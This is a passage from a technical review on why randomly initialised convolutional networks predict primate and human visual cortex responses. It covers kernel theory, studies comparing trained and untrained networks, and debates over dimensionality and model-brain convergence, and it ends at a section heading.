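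Wang and Ponce discussed the study in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on 4 December 2025, three weeks after the paper appeared. The Ponce Lab lists their article as a News and Views piece, a short expert commentary on new research. Their summary is more cautious than the release. They write that convolutional networks "may reflect" the brain's principles of visual processing even before training, and that structure alone "can help to explain" why models and brains align. That wording allows for training to explain the rest, which fits the human scores. They call structure an inductive bias in their title, a term that also suits a network that predicts a good deal of cortical activity but cannot tell scenes apart very well.

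By May 2026 the laboratory was summarising the evidence less favourably. Mehta and Bonner cite the study among several reports that random convolutional networks match or exceed trained ones in V1 and early visual cortex while falling "far behind them in higher areas". They attribute the success in early areas to the strong assumptions that convolution and pooling build into a network. Their summary agrees with the human results of 2025 but omits the near-tie with AlexNet in monkey IT, the most surprising score in the study.

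## Theory: why random convolutional features can predict brain responses

In the Johns Hopkins controls, extra width helped a convolutional network much less when the researchers scrambled the pixels, and not at all when they removed the ReLU. Computer scientists had already developed most of the mathematics that explains this, in order to fit flexible models to large datasets with little computation.

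### Random features and kernels

A **kernel** is a function that takes two images and returns a number for how similar they are. Any set of network features defines one: multiply the two images' values for each feature and add up the products. Ridge regression, the usual way to fit an encoding model, depends on the features only through these similarities. Its prediction for a new image s can take the form

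ŷ(s) = k(s)ᵀ(K + λI)⁻¹y

Here K is the table of similarities among the images used for fitting, k(s) lists the similarities between the new image and each of those, y holds the measured responses and λ is the ridge penalty. In the earlier example, the feature values are (−1, 0, 1), the responses are (−2, 0, 2) and λ = 2, so (K + λI)⁻¹y = (−0.5, 0, 0.5). A new image with feature value 1 has similarities (−1, 0, 1) to the three old ones, so the prediction is 0.5 + 0 + 0.5 = 1, the same as before. Because the prediction depends on the features only through these similarities, two networks with the same kernel get the same encoding score, however different their individual units are.

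Rahimi and Recht (2007), in *Random Features for Large-Scale Kernel Machines*, used this equivalence in reverse. A kernel method needs a table with a row and a column for every example, which means 250 billion entries for half a million examples. They replaced the table with D random nonlinear features whose products, averaged over the features, approximate the chosen kernel. For a given pair of inputs, they proved that the chance of an error of ε or more is at most

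2 exp(−Dε²/2)

For an error of 0.1, the bound is 0.45 with 300 features, 0.013 with 1,000 and less than one in a million with 3,000. The proof covers only kernels that depend on the difference between two inputs, so these figures don't apply directly to a ReLU network. They do show how quickly random features can become reliable as their number increases.

The type of feature matters as well as the number. On 522,000 forest-cover examples, ridge regression had an error of 2.2% with features from 50 randomly placed grids and 11.6% with 5,000 random wave-shaped features. The grid method took 25 minutes, while an exact kernel method took 44 hours to reach the same 2.2% error.

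Daniely, Frostig and Singer (2016), in *Toward Deeper Understanding of Neural Networks*, proved a similar result for deep networks. They separate a network's wiring plan from the number of copies of each unit, which in a convolutional network is the number of channels. The plan determines the kernel, and more copies bring a random network closer to it. With enough copies, the network can approximate any function in the family that the kernel defines by fitting only the last layer's weights. Widening a fully connected network therefore brings it closer to the fully connected kernel but cannot make that kernel convolutional. Daniely and colleagues also argue, without proving it, that convolutional kernels suit vision better.

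### The kernel of a wide ReLU layer

For a fully connected ReLU layer, Cho and Saul (2009), in *Kernel Methods for Deep Learning*, worked out the kernel exactly. Suppose every weight is a random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and there are no biases. As the layer widens, the average product of its units' responses to two inputs x and y approaches

k(x, y) = (1/2π) ‖x‖ ‖y‖ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

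where ‖x‖ and ‖y‖ are the lengths of the inputs, treated as lists of pixel values, and θ is the angle between them. For inputs of length 1, the values are as follows.

| Angle between inputs | Kernel without the ReLU | Kernel with the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0.5 |
| 60° | 0.5 | 0.304 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.159 |
| 180° | −1 | 0 |

At 0° the ReLU halves the value because it sets half of the units to zero. At 90° the sums entering a unit from the two inputs are statistically independent, so the value is the product of their averages after the ReLU. Each average is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399, which gives 0.399² ≈ 0.159. At 180° the value is zero because every unit that is active for one input is inactive for the other.

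The formula depends only on the lengths and the angle. Scrambling the pixels of every image in the same way changes neither, so the kernel of a fully connected layer does not depend on which pixels are neighbours.

Adding layers doesn't fix this weakness. Applying the formula repeatedly, scaled so that each image has a similarity of 1 with itself, gives two images at 90° a similarity of 0.32 after one layer, 0.49 after two and 0.60 after three. Daniely and colleagues proved that a very deep fully connected network ends up with a degenerate kernel, whatever nonlinear function its units use.

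### A moved edge

Three small images show what convolution changes. Each is a row of 20 pixels, where 0 is black and 1 is bright. Image A has a short bright edge at pixels 3 and 4. Image B has the same edge at pixels 13 and 14. Image C has two separate dots, at pixels 8 and 12. No two of the images share a bright pixel.

For a wide fully connected layer, every pair of different images is at 90°. Each image has length √2, so each pair has a similarity of 0.159 × 2 = 0.318, compared with 1 for an image and itself. In this layer, A and B are no more similar than A and C, even though A and B contain the same edge.

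The next step applies a convolutional filter with the weights (1, −2, 3), then a ReLU, then an average over all 20 positions. For A, the nonzero sums are 3, 1, −1 and 1, and the ReLU sets −1 to zero, so the total is 5 and the average is 0.25. B gives the same four sums ten pixels further along, so its average is also 0.25. For C, each dot gives 3, −2 and 1, which the ReLU turns into 3, 0 and 1, so the total for both dots is 8 and the average is 0.4. The output therefore stays the same when the edge moves but differs for the dots. In a real photograph the match would be only nearly exact, because an edge can move close to the border and the background changes too.

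Without the ReLU, the sums for A total 3 + 1 − 1 + 1 = 4 and those for C total 2 × (3 − 2 + 1) = 4. All three images then average 0.2, because the average output of a linear filter over the whole image is just the overall brightness multiplied by a constant.

The averaging is as important as the filter. If the readout keeps each position separate, the filter's responses to A and B never fall in the same place, and the similarity between the two images is 0. Novak, Xiao and colleagues (2018) proved a general version of this in *Bayesian Deep Convolutional Networks with Many Channels are Gaussian Processes*. With infinitely many channels and no pooling, a random convolutional network has the same kernel as a network whose local filters differ from one position to the next. Repeating a filter across the image therefore changes the kernel only when pooling combines the positions.

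This partly separates the effects of locality and repetition, which the scrambling control did not do. In a very wide random network, locality helps on its own, but repetition helps only with pooling. Novak and colleagues saw the same pattern when they used these kernels to classify CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. The fully connected kernel did worst, local filters did better and convolution with pooling did best. The pooled kernel had an error of 22.6%, compared with 14.9% for a trained convolutional network with pooling, so learned filters still had a clear advantage.

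The example also shows a weakness of random filters. When averaged over a very large number of them, the kernel gives a similarity of 1 for A and B and about 0.98 for A and C. The pooled features depend mostly on how much light there is, so they differ only slightly between an edge and two dots.

In *Prune and distill*, Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) found a similar bias in VGG-16, a convolutional network with 3 × 3 filters. The weights in a small random filter often have mostly the same sign, so its response is roughly proportional to the brightness of the image patch it covers. Training removed much of this brightness information from the first layer, and single units in the early layers came to carry more information about contrast and orientation. In an untrained network, an encoding model can still recover some of the information that single units lack by subtracting one filter's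 response from another's, but it needs more data to find shape information in these small differences.

### Why extra width needs a nonlinearity

Suppose the layer before the last has 100 channels and the last layer uses 3 × 3 filters. At each position, a filter in the last layer receives 900 numbers. Without a ReLU, its response is a weighted sum of those numbers, and only 900 such sums can be independent. The 901st random filter is a combination of the first 900, which the encoding model could have formed by itself. In matrix terms, if X has d columns and W is any matrix, then

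rank(XW) ≤ d

however many columns W has. The rank is the number of independent directions. This argument is a proof, provided that whatever follows the filters is also linear, as averaging is. Taking the largest value in each neighbourhood is not linear, so max pooling after the last layer would let extra filters add a little.

The kernel leads to the same conclusion. As a linear layer gets wider, the average product of its responses to x and y approaches x · y, the kernel of its input. In the limit, the encoding model would do just as well using the previous layer. Cho and Saul point out that stacking linear kernels is equally pointless, because the result is the original input.

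With a ReLU, the limit no longer holds. From a single input x, linear units can produce only multiples of x, but adding the outputs of two ReLU units can give ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) = |x|. This helps predict neurons that respond equally to light-to-dark and dark-to-light edges, as many V1 neurons do. In a layer with many inputs, each random filter gives a nonzero output for a different set of patches, so new filters can keep adding independent features until there are as many features as images.

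### Early results with random filters

Engineers found random filters useful for object recognition before anyone compared them with the NSD. In 2009 Jarrett and colleagues reported that random filters could do nearly as well as learned ones on a small collection of photographs, if the architecture included rectification and pooling. In 2011 Saxe and colleagues explained part of this by showing that convolution and pooling make even random filters selective for some patterns and tolerant of shifts. They also proposed testing architectures with random weights first and training only the promising ones.

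Daniely and colleagues later gave that shortcut a theoretical basis, since fitting only the last layer shows what the architecture's kernel can do. *Convolutional Kernel Networks* (2014) built kernels directly into a convolutional design and came close to the best results of the time on several small image datasets. In neuroscience, *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution* (2026) refers to the 2011 finding that random networks have non-trivial visual structure.

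These early studies judged random filters by how well they supported recognition. The Johns Hopkins networks predicted responses in monkey IT well without being good at recognition, so a theory of why they did has to account for the brain responses too.

### A theory of the encoding score

Canatar and colleagues supply such a theory. It breaks the similarity table for all the images in an experiment into separate patterns, called eigenvectors. Each pattern assigns a number to every image. Its eigenvalue, written μᵢ here, measures how strongly the network's features vary along it. The share of the brain response that follows the same pattern is Wᵢ. With p images for fitting, the expected prediction error is

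E(p) = Σᵢ Wᵢ Eᵢ(p), where Eᵢ(p) = κ² / [(1 − γ)(pμᵢ + κ)²]

The constants κ and γ depend on the eigenvalues, the number of images and the ridge penalty. An error of 1 means the regression explains nothing. Eᵢ depends on the network and the dataset's size, while Wᵢ measures how well the network's patterns line up with the brain's.

For example, suppose a network has ten strong patterns with an eigenvalue of 81 and ten weak ones with an eigenvalue of 1. There are 100 images for fitting, and the penalty is such that κ = 900, which makes γ = 0.082. For a strong pattern,

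Eᵢ = 900² / [0.918 × (8,100 + 900)²] ≈ 0.01

and for a weak pattern,

Eᵢ = 900² / [0.918 × (100 + 900)²] ≈ 0.88

The regression learns the strong patterns almost completely, leaving an error of 0.01, but it barely learns the weak ones, where the error is 0.88. If 80% of a neuron's response lies along the strong patterns and the rest along the weak ones, the total error is 0.8 × 0.01 + 0.2 × 0.88 ≈ 0.18. If only 20% lies along the strong patterns, the error is 0.71. The eigenvalues are the same in both cases, so the difference in error comes entirely from how much of the response lies along the strong patterns.

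A pattern with an eigenvalue of zero can't be learned, however many images the experimenter adds. This is the same limit as in the rank argument, where a linear layer has a maximum number of independent directions and can't capture any part of the brain response outside them. Widening a ReLU layer can give more patterns a nonzero eigenvalue.

The formula also suggests why the Johns Hopkins team could reduce its wide layer to fewer principal components without losing much of the score. Most of the predictive accuracy comes from the strong patterns, which in a wide layer depend mainly on the architecture and the images and little on the particular filters drawn. A few hundred channels are enough for a rough estimate of those patterns, which improves with a few thousand.

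Canatar and colleagues checked the formula against real regressions. Predicted and measured errors agreed closely for V4 and IT (R² = 0.97, 3,200 images) and slightly less closely for V1 and V2 (R² = 0.9, 135 images). The theory assumes that a neuron responds identically each time to the same image, which real neurons don't, and it becomes less accurate when few images are left for testing.

They then used it to find out what training changes. They took trained and random versions of ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network, and calculated the error that would result from combining the eigenvalues of one with the alignment of the other. For IT, using the trained network's alignment gave a much lower error with either set of eigenvalues. The random network's eigenvalues fell off much faster, but that hardly affected the error. So a convolutional architecture of ordinary width doesn't by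 itself produce features that line up with IT as well as learned ones do.

### Does higher dimensionality help?

Elmoznino and Bonner, two of the authors of the Johns Hopkins study, had argued in 2022 that models with high *latent dimensionality* predict visual cortex better. The measure, also called effective dimensionality, is

ED = (Σᵢ μᵢ)² / Σᵢ μᵢ²

Four equal eigenvalues give an ED of 4. Eigenvalues of 97, 1, 1 and 1 give 100² / 9,412 ≈ 1.06, because nearly all the variation lies along a single pattern. ED measures how evenly a network's variation is spread, so a layer with thousands of channels can have a low ED.

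The later experiment follows from this idea, because adding random features is an easy way to test whether high dimensionality helps. There is also evidence that the brain has many dimensions to match. In a conference abstract, Bonner and co-authors (2024) reported that trained networks and human visual cortex share representations spanning thousands of dimensions.

However, Canatar and colleagues found little relationship between ED and prediction error when they used all of a network's features. They could reproduce the earlier correlation in IT only after averaging each channel over the whole image, as Elmoznino and Bonner had done in some of their analyses. The averaged features also predicted brain responses less accurately, so the averaging had discarded useful information. Their theory explains why ED alone can't determine the prediction error. In the example with 20 patterns, ED is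 about 10.2 in both cases, but the errors are 0.19 and 0.71.

Other measurements also count against a simple rule that higher dimensionality is better. *Scale-Invariance Drives Convergence in AI and Brain Representations* (2025) found that a network's average dimensionality only weakly predicted how well its features matched human fMRI data. Networks whose dimensionality stayed stable across scales of analysis matched the brain better.

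In rats, Muratore and colleagues found that the dimensionality of responses to objects rises from V1 through two further visual areas and then falls in the last area they studied. They measured the number of coordinates needed to describe a possibly curved set of responses, which is different from ED, so their result doesn't refute Elmoznino and Bonner. But it suggests that the best dimensionality for a model depends on which area the model is meant to predict.

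Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) raise a more basic objection, to regression itself. In *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?*, they argue that researchers who select networks for their regression scores have mostly rediscovered general properties of linear regression. A later version, *Maximizing Neural Regression Scores May Not Identify Good Models of the Brain*, starts from a case in which the most predictive models were inconsistent with key properties of the neural circuit they were supposed to explain.

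*Model–Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) reports a similar danger in simulations of behavioural data. Researchers generated data from a known model and tested whether a flexible linear fit would identify that model among its competitors. The fit identified the right model less than 80% of the time, even with millions of simulated trials. The errors were partly related to the effective dimensionality of the fitted features.

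Matching the feature counts in the Johns Hopkins comparison only partly addresses this objection, because equal numbers of features can have very different effective dimensionalities. A deep fully connected network with random weights produces similar features for all images, so a few patterns probably dominate those features. Some of the network's disadvantage could come from giving the regression less variety, regardless of which brain it is predicting. Comparing the architectures at equal effective dimensionality, or measuring the alignment terms Wᵢ for each, would show how much of the disadvantage this explains.

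### From the theorems to the experiment

The theorems about deep convolutional kernels assume that every hidden layer grows wider, whereas the Johns Hopkins team widened only the last one. The kernel still converges to a limit in that case, because each new filter is drawn independently and applied to the same inputs. But the limit depends on the random filters in the earlier layers, so networks with different random initializations could approach different kernels and different brain scores.

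Novak and colleagues estimated a kernel by averaging over many random networks, and found that the accuracy of the estimate depends on the number of channels multiplied by the number of networks. This suggests a way to test whether the expansion model works by approximating a kernel. If it does, pooling the features of ten narrow random networks should do about as well as using one network that is ten times as wide. If the pooled features did much worse, the wide network's advantage would need another explanation.

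Mathematics only partly explains why architectures differ in how well they predict brain responses. It shows that each architecture has its own kernel and that a fully connected kernel ignores which pixels are neighbours. Researchers have to measure whether a kernel matches cortical responses, because that depends on the brain and the images. The convolutional kernel probably matches them because its built-in assumptions, local patterns and tolerance of shifts, suit both photographs and the ventral stream. The scrambling control supports this explanation but doesn't prove it.

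The transformers' low scores are harder to explain. According to Novak and colleagues, later work extended the same kind of limit to networks with attention, so a very wide random transformer has a kernel too. The limit theorems don't imply that this kernel should predict cortical responses worse than a convolutional one. Explaining the measured scores would require working out which images a random transformer represents similarly and comparing them with the images that evoke similar responses in the brain.

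## Trained and untrained networks compared across visual areas

Several groups have scored a trained network and an untrained copy of it on the same brain data to isolate the effect of training. In the most direct of these comparisons, training barely improves the score in V1 but improves it considerably in IT. The near-tie in monkey IT is therefore the Johns Hopkins result that most needs explaining.

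### Nine networks and human IT

Early comparisons gave conflicting results on whether training improves a network's match to brain data. Storrs and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Truzzi and Cusack in which untrained networks matched brain data better than trained ones. Truzzi and Cusack used each layer's features without reweighting them to fit the brain data.

Storrs and colleagues tested both ways of treating the features. They used fMRI data from 24 people who viewed 62 images of faces, objects and places on a grey background. For each of their nine convolutional networks, they made an untrained copy by replacing each layer's weights with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. They then used RSA to compare the networks with human IT.

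With the features as they stood, training helped surprisingly little. Only five of the nine networks had any layer in which the trained copy scored significantly higher. The benefit became clear when the researchers combined the layers of each network and reweighted 100 principal components within each layer to fit IT. On average, the networks explained these shares of the variance that a perfect model could explain:

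| | Features as they stand | Features reweighted to fit IT |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained | 0.19 | 0.48 |

If the gains from training and reweighting had added up, the trained and reweighted networks would have scored 0.28. They scored 0.48, which suggests that training had produced features useful for predicting IT, but in the wrong proportions, so plain RSA missed much of their value. This may be one reason Truzzi and Cusack saw no benefit from training, though it doesn't explain why their untrained networks scored higher than the trained ones.

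The limit of 100 components probably did not lower the untrained networks' scores. The researchers varied the number from 1 to 3,000 in one network, MobileNet, and found that scores levelled off by about 50 components, with or without training.

Storrs and colleagues found that training improved the match with human V1 too. They had expected that training might matter less there, because in an earlier study random networks had predicted mouse visual cortex as well as trained ones. Later work with many more images led to a different conclusion about V1.

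### A small gap in V1 and a large one in IT

Farahat (2025), in *On the predictive and explanative roles of deep neural networks in neuroscience*, describes a study with Martin Vinck. They used recordings from 166 V1 neurons in two macaques, recordings from 168 IT sites in two macaques that viewed 3,200 greyscale images, and human fMRI data from the NSD. Their main network was VGG16. For each convolutional layer, they fitted a linear map on 80% of the images and took the median correlation between predicted and measured responses on the rest.

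The trained and random versions of VGG16 differed. VO1 and VO2 are higher visual areas on the underside of the human brain.

| Area | Trained score minus random score |
|---|---|
| Macaque V1 | 0.009 |
| Human V1, ventral part | 0.008 |
| Human V1, dorsal part | 0.012 |
| Macaque IT | 0.132 |
| Human VO1 | 0.138 |
| Human VO2 | 0.176 |

ResNet50, Inception and DenseNet, three other convolutional networks, gave similar results.

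Farahat and Vinck also scored VGG16 after every pass through its training images. Its accuracy at recognising objects rose steadily, and its IT score mostly rose too. But its V1 score fell noticeably after the first pass and recovered only at the end of training. VGG16 predicted V1 about as well before training as after it, so its ability to predict V1 doesn't come from learning to recognise objects.

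A near-tie in V1 could mean that random features are as good as possible there, or that object recognition is the wrong training for V1. To find out, Farahat and Vinck built small convolutional networks and trained all their weights directly on the brain data. In V1, these networks outperformed their random counterparts by 0.045 with average pooling and 0.068 with max pooling. In the higher areas, the differences were 0.214 and 0.196, respectively. So V1 has some structure that random filters don't capture, but far less than the higher areas do.

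Farahat and Vinck disagree with Storrs and colleagues about human V1. Both groups used human fMRI, so the species and recording method cannot explain the disagreement. But Storrs and colleagues compared patterns of similarity among 62 isolated objects, whereas Farahat and Vinck predicted responses to thousands of natural scenes. Leutenegger's 2026 studies of V1, in which untrained networks beat trained ones under some conditions, also suggest that the result depends on how researchers score the networks.

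Matching V2, the next area along the ventral stream, may already require some learning. *Deep neural networks capture texture sensitivity in V2* selected the 103 units of a convolutional network that best matched recordings from V2. With random weights, the remaining error was between 0.50 and 0.53, depending on how the units were selected. The error was lower with weights learned from natural images.

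### What a random network needs to predict V1

The small networks also allowed Farahat and Vinck to change one part of the architecture at a time. They tried average and max pooling with four activation functions: the ReLU, two smoother curves and a linear function. Among the random networks, those with the ReLU did best in every area. Max pooling considerably helped the networks with other functions but made little difference to those with the ReLU. This agrees with the Johns Hopkins control in which removing the ReLU lowered the scores.

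They suspected that the successful designs had something more general in common, and measured the *complexity* of each network's output. They approximated the output by a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard set of curves that bend more as their order increases. The complexity is the average of the orders, weighted by how much each one contributes. A straight line has a complexity of 1. An output made up of three quarters order 1 and one quarter order 3 has a complexity of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 = 1.5.

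Across random and trained networks, complexity accounted for 81% to 86% of the variation in V1 scores. Random networks predicted V1 about as well as trained networks of similar complexity. In the higher areas, complexity accounted for only 55% to 63% of the variation, and trained networks did much better than random ones of similar complexity.

In another control, the researchers shuffled the convolutional weights of the trained networks, which kept the same weights but destroyed their arrangement, and then fitted a new linear map. The scores fell much more in the higher areas than in V1, so predicting IT responses depends on the specific filters learned in training.

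Farahat and Vinck filled handwritten digits with patches of ten different textures and tested how well networks could identify either the texture or the digit. Random ReLU networks identified the texture almost as well as trained ones but were much worse at identifying the digit, which suggests that the learned filters matter more for recognizing digits than textures. Telling ten textures apart is probably easier than reproducing the responses of individual V2 neurons, which may be why random weights were good enough for the texture task but fell short in the V2 study.

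Even in V1, a network can have a good encoding score without its units behaving like neurons. Random ReLU units were more selective for edge orientation than other random units, but training on V1 data made them still more selective and closer to real V1 neurons. Across all the networks, those with more V1-like selectivity predicted V1 better, but trained networks with nearly equal encoding scores differed widely in selectivity.

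### Why monkey IT came out differently at Johns Hopkins

The two groups agree about early visual cortex and about higher areas in humans, where the Johns Hopkins networks also fell well short of a trained network. They seem to disagree about monkey IT, where training raised VGG16's score by 0.132, yet the best untrained Johns Hopkins networks rivalled AlexNet.

Species is unlikely to be the reason. Farahat and Vinck found nearly the same gap in monkey IT (0.132) as in human VO1 (0.138), so monkey cortex is not generally easier for untrained networks to predict.

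The dataset is also an unlikely reason, because the recordings are very similar and may overlap. Both contain 168 IT sites, and Hong worked on both of the studies that produced them. The image sets differ somewhat, with 2,560 images in the version used for Brain-Score and 3,200 in the other.

The available evidence doesn't suggest that AlexNet is much easier to match than VGG16. Storrs and colleagues tested both on human IT and found that, after training and fitting, the differences among all nine networks were no larger than those among people. AlexNet could still be weaker on monkey recordings.

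The remaining difference is the design of the untrained network. VGG16 has 13 convolutional layers with at most 512 channels each, whereas the expansion model has five convolutional layers and can have thousands of channels in the last. The Johns Hopkins scores rose with the number of channels in that layer, so an untrained network of ordinary width would probably do worse. Depth may matter too. In the theory of random fully connected networks, each additional layer makes the responses to different images more similar, and a similar effect could make a deep random convolutional network perform worse.

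Selection probably also contributes to the difference. The Johns Hopkins team built dozens of architectures, and the comparison with AlexNet is for the best of them, while Farahat and Vinck used standard networks that engineers had designed to work well after training.

The two findings are compatible because an untrained network of one design can tie with a trained network of another even if training would improve both. Widening the last layer of a random VGG16 and scoring it on the same IT sites would show how far width alone can close the 0.132 gap.

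### How alignment grows with training

To cover the range between untrained and fully trained networks, Gokce and Schrimpf (2024) used training sets that ranged from one image per category to full datasets of more than a million images. They scored each network on how closely it matched activity in monkey V1, V2, V4 and IT, and on how closely its object-recognition errors resembled those of primates.

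ResNets and EfficientNets, two families of convolutional networks, had high brain alignment before training. Vision transformers started lower and needed more data before their alignment began to rise. With enough training, all the families reached similar alignment.

Convolution alone evidently doesn't guarantee good scores without training. ConvNeXt is a convolutional network, but its designers borrowed several features from transformers, and it started low, as the transformers did. The method may exaggerate the difference, though. Gokce and Schrimpf used fully trained networks to choose which layer to compare with each brain area, and that layer may not be the best one in an untrained network.

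The benefit of more training increased along the ventral stream. It was smallest in V1, larger in V2 and V4, and larger again in IT. The match with behaviour gained most of all. Its fitted curve is

S = 1 − 1.4 C^(−0.06)

where C is the computation spent on training, in the same units as the earlier formula for neural alignment. Going from C = 10⁶ to 10⁷ raises the behavioural score from 0.39 to 0.47, about four times the gain in the neural score. Training continues to make networks' choices more like those of primates after it has mostly stopped improving their predictions of neurons.

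Adding training images also helped more than enlarging the networks. Gokce and Schrimpf estimated that the number of images should grow as C^0.7 and the number of weights as C^0.3, where C is the amount of computation. Ten times the computation would therefore be best used on about five times as many images and twice as many weights.

Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and DINOv3*, followed the process across the whole human cortex. DINOv3 is a vision transformer from Meta that learns from unlabelled images. The researchers trained eight versions from scratch, varying network size, amount of training and type of image. They compared these with the NSD and with magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings, which track the magnetic fields of brain activity over milliseconds.

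The largest network's encoding score, averaged over voxels, was 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterwards. These averages are low because they cover much of the cortex, including regions that respond only weakly to images. The best voxel had a score of 0.45.

The score reached half its final value of 0.09 after about 2% of the training. The untrained network already scored 0.03, so the rise to 0.045 was only a quarter of its total gain. That 2% of the training used about 800 million images. A person who took in three new views every second for 16 hours a day would need almost 13 years to see that many.

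Early visual areas reached their half-way point first and prefrontal areas last. Across regions, the training time required correlated at 0.91 with distance from V1. Regions that needed more training also tended to expand more between infancy and adulthood in people, with a correlation of 0.88. These correlations don't show that the brain learns the way the network does, since regions far from V1 differ from it in many respects.

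Training also changed how DINOv3's layers matched the brain. In the trained model, early layers best predict areas near V1 and the earliest brain responses, while late layers best predict areas farther from V1 and later responses. At the start of training, this order tended to be reversed, so the layers of an untrained transformer don't necessarily follow the order of the visual areas.

Network size had a modest effect. Increasing the number of weights about fiftyfold, from 21 million to 1.1 billion, raised the average score from 0.096 to 0.107, mostly by improving predictions of higher areas.

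To test whether the type of image matters, Raugel and colleagues trained three networks of the same size, each on ten million images of one kind: everyday photographs, satellite pictures or microscope images of cells. Training on any of them improved the scores, but everyday photographs worked best, even in V1. The researchers say this may be because participants in the brain studies also viewed everyday photographs, and they suggest recording brain responses to other kinds of image.

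DINOv3 is a transformer, so its low score before training is weak evidence about untrained convolutional networks. The researchers also compared trained and untrained versions of seven other models, including convolutional networks, and all seven scored higher after training. The untrained versions differed more from one another than the trained versions did.

### Why architecture matters less after training

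Several of these studies also found that training narrowed the differences between networks' scores. In V1, the scores of Farahat and Vinck's small nonlinear networks varied by 0.106 with random weights and by only 0.009 after training. Of the nine networks that Storrs and colleagues tested, MobileNet matched human IT least well before any training or fitting and best after both. With fitted features, a network's score before training barely predicted its score after training, with a correlation of 0.07.

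Only the architecture and the random draw of weights determine an untrained network's features, so nothing compensates for a poor architecture. During training, the images and the task also shape the features. If different architectures are flexible enough to learn the same useful features, their scores will converge, and an architecture that scores higher before training will mainly need less data to reach the same score.

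Chen and Bonner found direct evidence that trained networks come to share features. When they reduced each network in their study to fewer than ten of the dimensions it shared most widely with other networks, its similarity to the human brain hardly changed.

Mahner, Lam and colleagues, including Bonner, examined what the shared dimensions contain in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026). They showed 22,248 photographs of 1,854 kinds of object to 162 models and, for each model, calculated how similar its responses were to every pair of photographs. They then broke each model's table of similarities into 50 dimensions. Each dimension gives every photograph a value of zero or more. For example, one dimension might have high values for animals and another for red things.

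For two dimensions w and v from different models, the agreement is

s = (w · v)² / (‖w‖² ‖v‖²)

Suppose three photographs have the values (3, 4, 0) on one dimension and (4, 3, 0) on another. Then w · v = 24 and both squared lengths are 25, so s = 576/625 ≈ 0.92. A dimension with the values (0, 0, 5) would have an agreement of 0 with either. The researchers matched up the dimensions of each pair of models and averaged each dimension's agreement with its partners. They corrected this average for chance and called the result the dimension's universality.

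Universality ranged from almost 0 to 0.54. Repeated runs on the same model agreed at only about 0.84, so the most universal dimensions reached roughly two thirds of the highest possible score. Human raters found no meaning in 78% of the least universal dimensions. Of the most universal, 80% grouped photographs by a recognisable concept, sometimes combined with a similar appearance.

Mahner and colleagues compared 64 models that had all learned the same classification task, including 34 convolutional networks and 21 transformers. Architecture had no statistically significant effect on universality. It could still account for anything from none to 29% of the variation, but these results give little reason to think that convolutional networks learn a special set of dimensions.

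Models with more universal dimensions also predicted monkey IT better, with a correlation of 0.74 across models. They also better predicted which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out. *Local Intrinsic Dimension of Representations Predicts Alignment and Generalization in AI Models (2026)* found a related pattern in human fMRI data, where the trained models that aligned best with the brain also aligned best with one another.

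Untrained networks scored close to the minimum on universality, so random weights do not produce the dimensions that trained networks share. This helps explain why training matters so much in IT, but it also makes the success of the wide Johns Hopkins networks in monkey IT more puzzling. Extra width may let a linear map recover some of the shared dimensions from many weak random features, or the networks may predict other parts of the IT response. Measuring which shared dimensions a linear map can recover from the expansion model would help decide between these explanations.

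### Where convergence with the brain fails

If trained networks converge on one another and on the brain, larger and better networks should eventually predict the brain almost perfectly. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a general version of this idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks trained on large and varied data tend towards the same representation of the world. They speculated that the brain's visual representation is another example of this convergence.

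In *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, Mineault (2026) accepts convergence as the default but argues that neuroscientists should study the exceptions. The most obvious exception is that artificial networks still explain only about half the variance in the responses of IT neurons. Scores have stayed near that level for ten years. According to Mineault, networks that classify more than about 70% of ImageNet photographs correctly tend to explain less of the variance in higher visual areas than somewhat less accurate networks.

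Models can look better when they are compared with human fMRI data. *Only Brains Align with Brains (2026)* found that the best models predicted a person's visual cortex as well as another person's brain did, or better. The two findings are compatible because one person's brain is an imperfect predictor of another's, so a model can match it while missing much of what individual neurons do. The study also found that very different models scored about equally, and concluded that such scores are not a reliable way to rank them.

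Mineault's second exception concerns features that networks have and brains lack. Encoding models usually predict neurons from a network's units. In 2026 Muzellec and Kar tried to predict the units from neurons and found this harder. Networks therefore seem to contain many features that cannot be found in the recorded brain responses. The reverse predictions worked better for networks trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to images, so some of the extra features may be fragile ones that brains don't have.

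This seems to conflict with the few shared dimensions that Chen and Bonner found. Mineault suggests that their method, which combined principal components with RSA, mainly detects the dimensions along which responses vary most. For example, a network could have five dimensions in common with other networks, each carrying 18% of the variance, and 100 unique ones, each carrying 0.1%. It would appear very similar to the others under RSA because the shared dimensions account for 90% of the variance, even though 100 of its 105 dimensions are unique.

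The brain's responses vary along many dimensions, each weaker than the last. In mouse V1, Stringer and colleagues (2019) found that the variance along the nth strongest dimension falls roughly as 1/n^α, with α close to 1. Kong and colleagues (2022) found a similar value in macaque V1. Stringer and colleagues argued that a slower fall would make the neural code change erratically between similar images, while a faster one would reduce how much it could represent. According to Mineault, artificial networks balance capacity and robustness differently from the brain.

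*Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026) used repeated fMRI scans to find the reproducible dimensions of a person's brain response, and measured how well a model recovers each one. It found that models with good overall scores could still miss some of these dimensions.

Reverse prediction would be a demanding test for very wide random networks, because many of their thousands of random filters probably correspond to nothing in the brain. *Brain hierarchy score* provides some evidence from networks of ordinary width. It used human fMRI responses to predict the units of 29 networks, in both trained and untrained versions. In the untrained versions, units in the higher layers were harder to predict from V4 and the areas beyond it, and the layers of most networks matched the order of the visual areas much less closely.

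## Reanalyses: how the choice of measure changes the ranking

Training changes encoding scores only slightly in V1, so small choices in the analysis can decide which network ranks higher. Nils Leutenegger, an independent researcher in Switzerland, documented one such case in four papers. In April 2026 he reported that an untrained network beat a trained one at V1. By November he had traced that lead to one step in how he had prepared the brain data.

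### An untrained network ahead at V1

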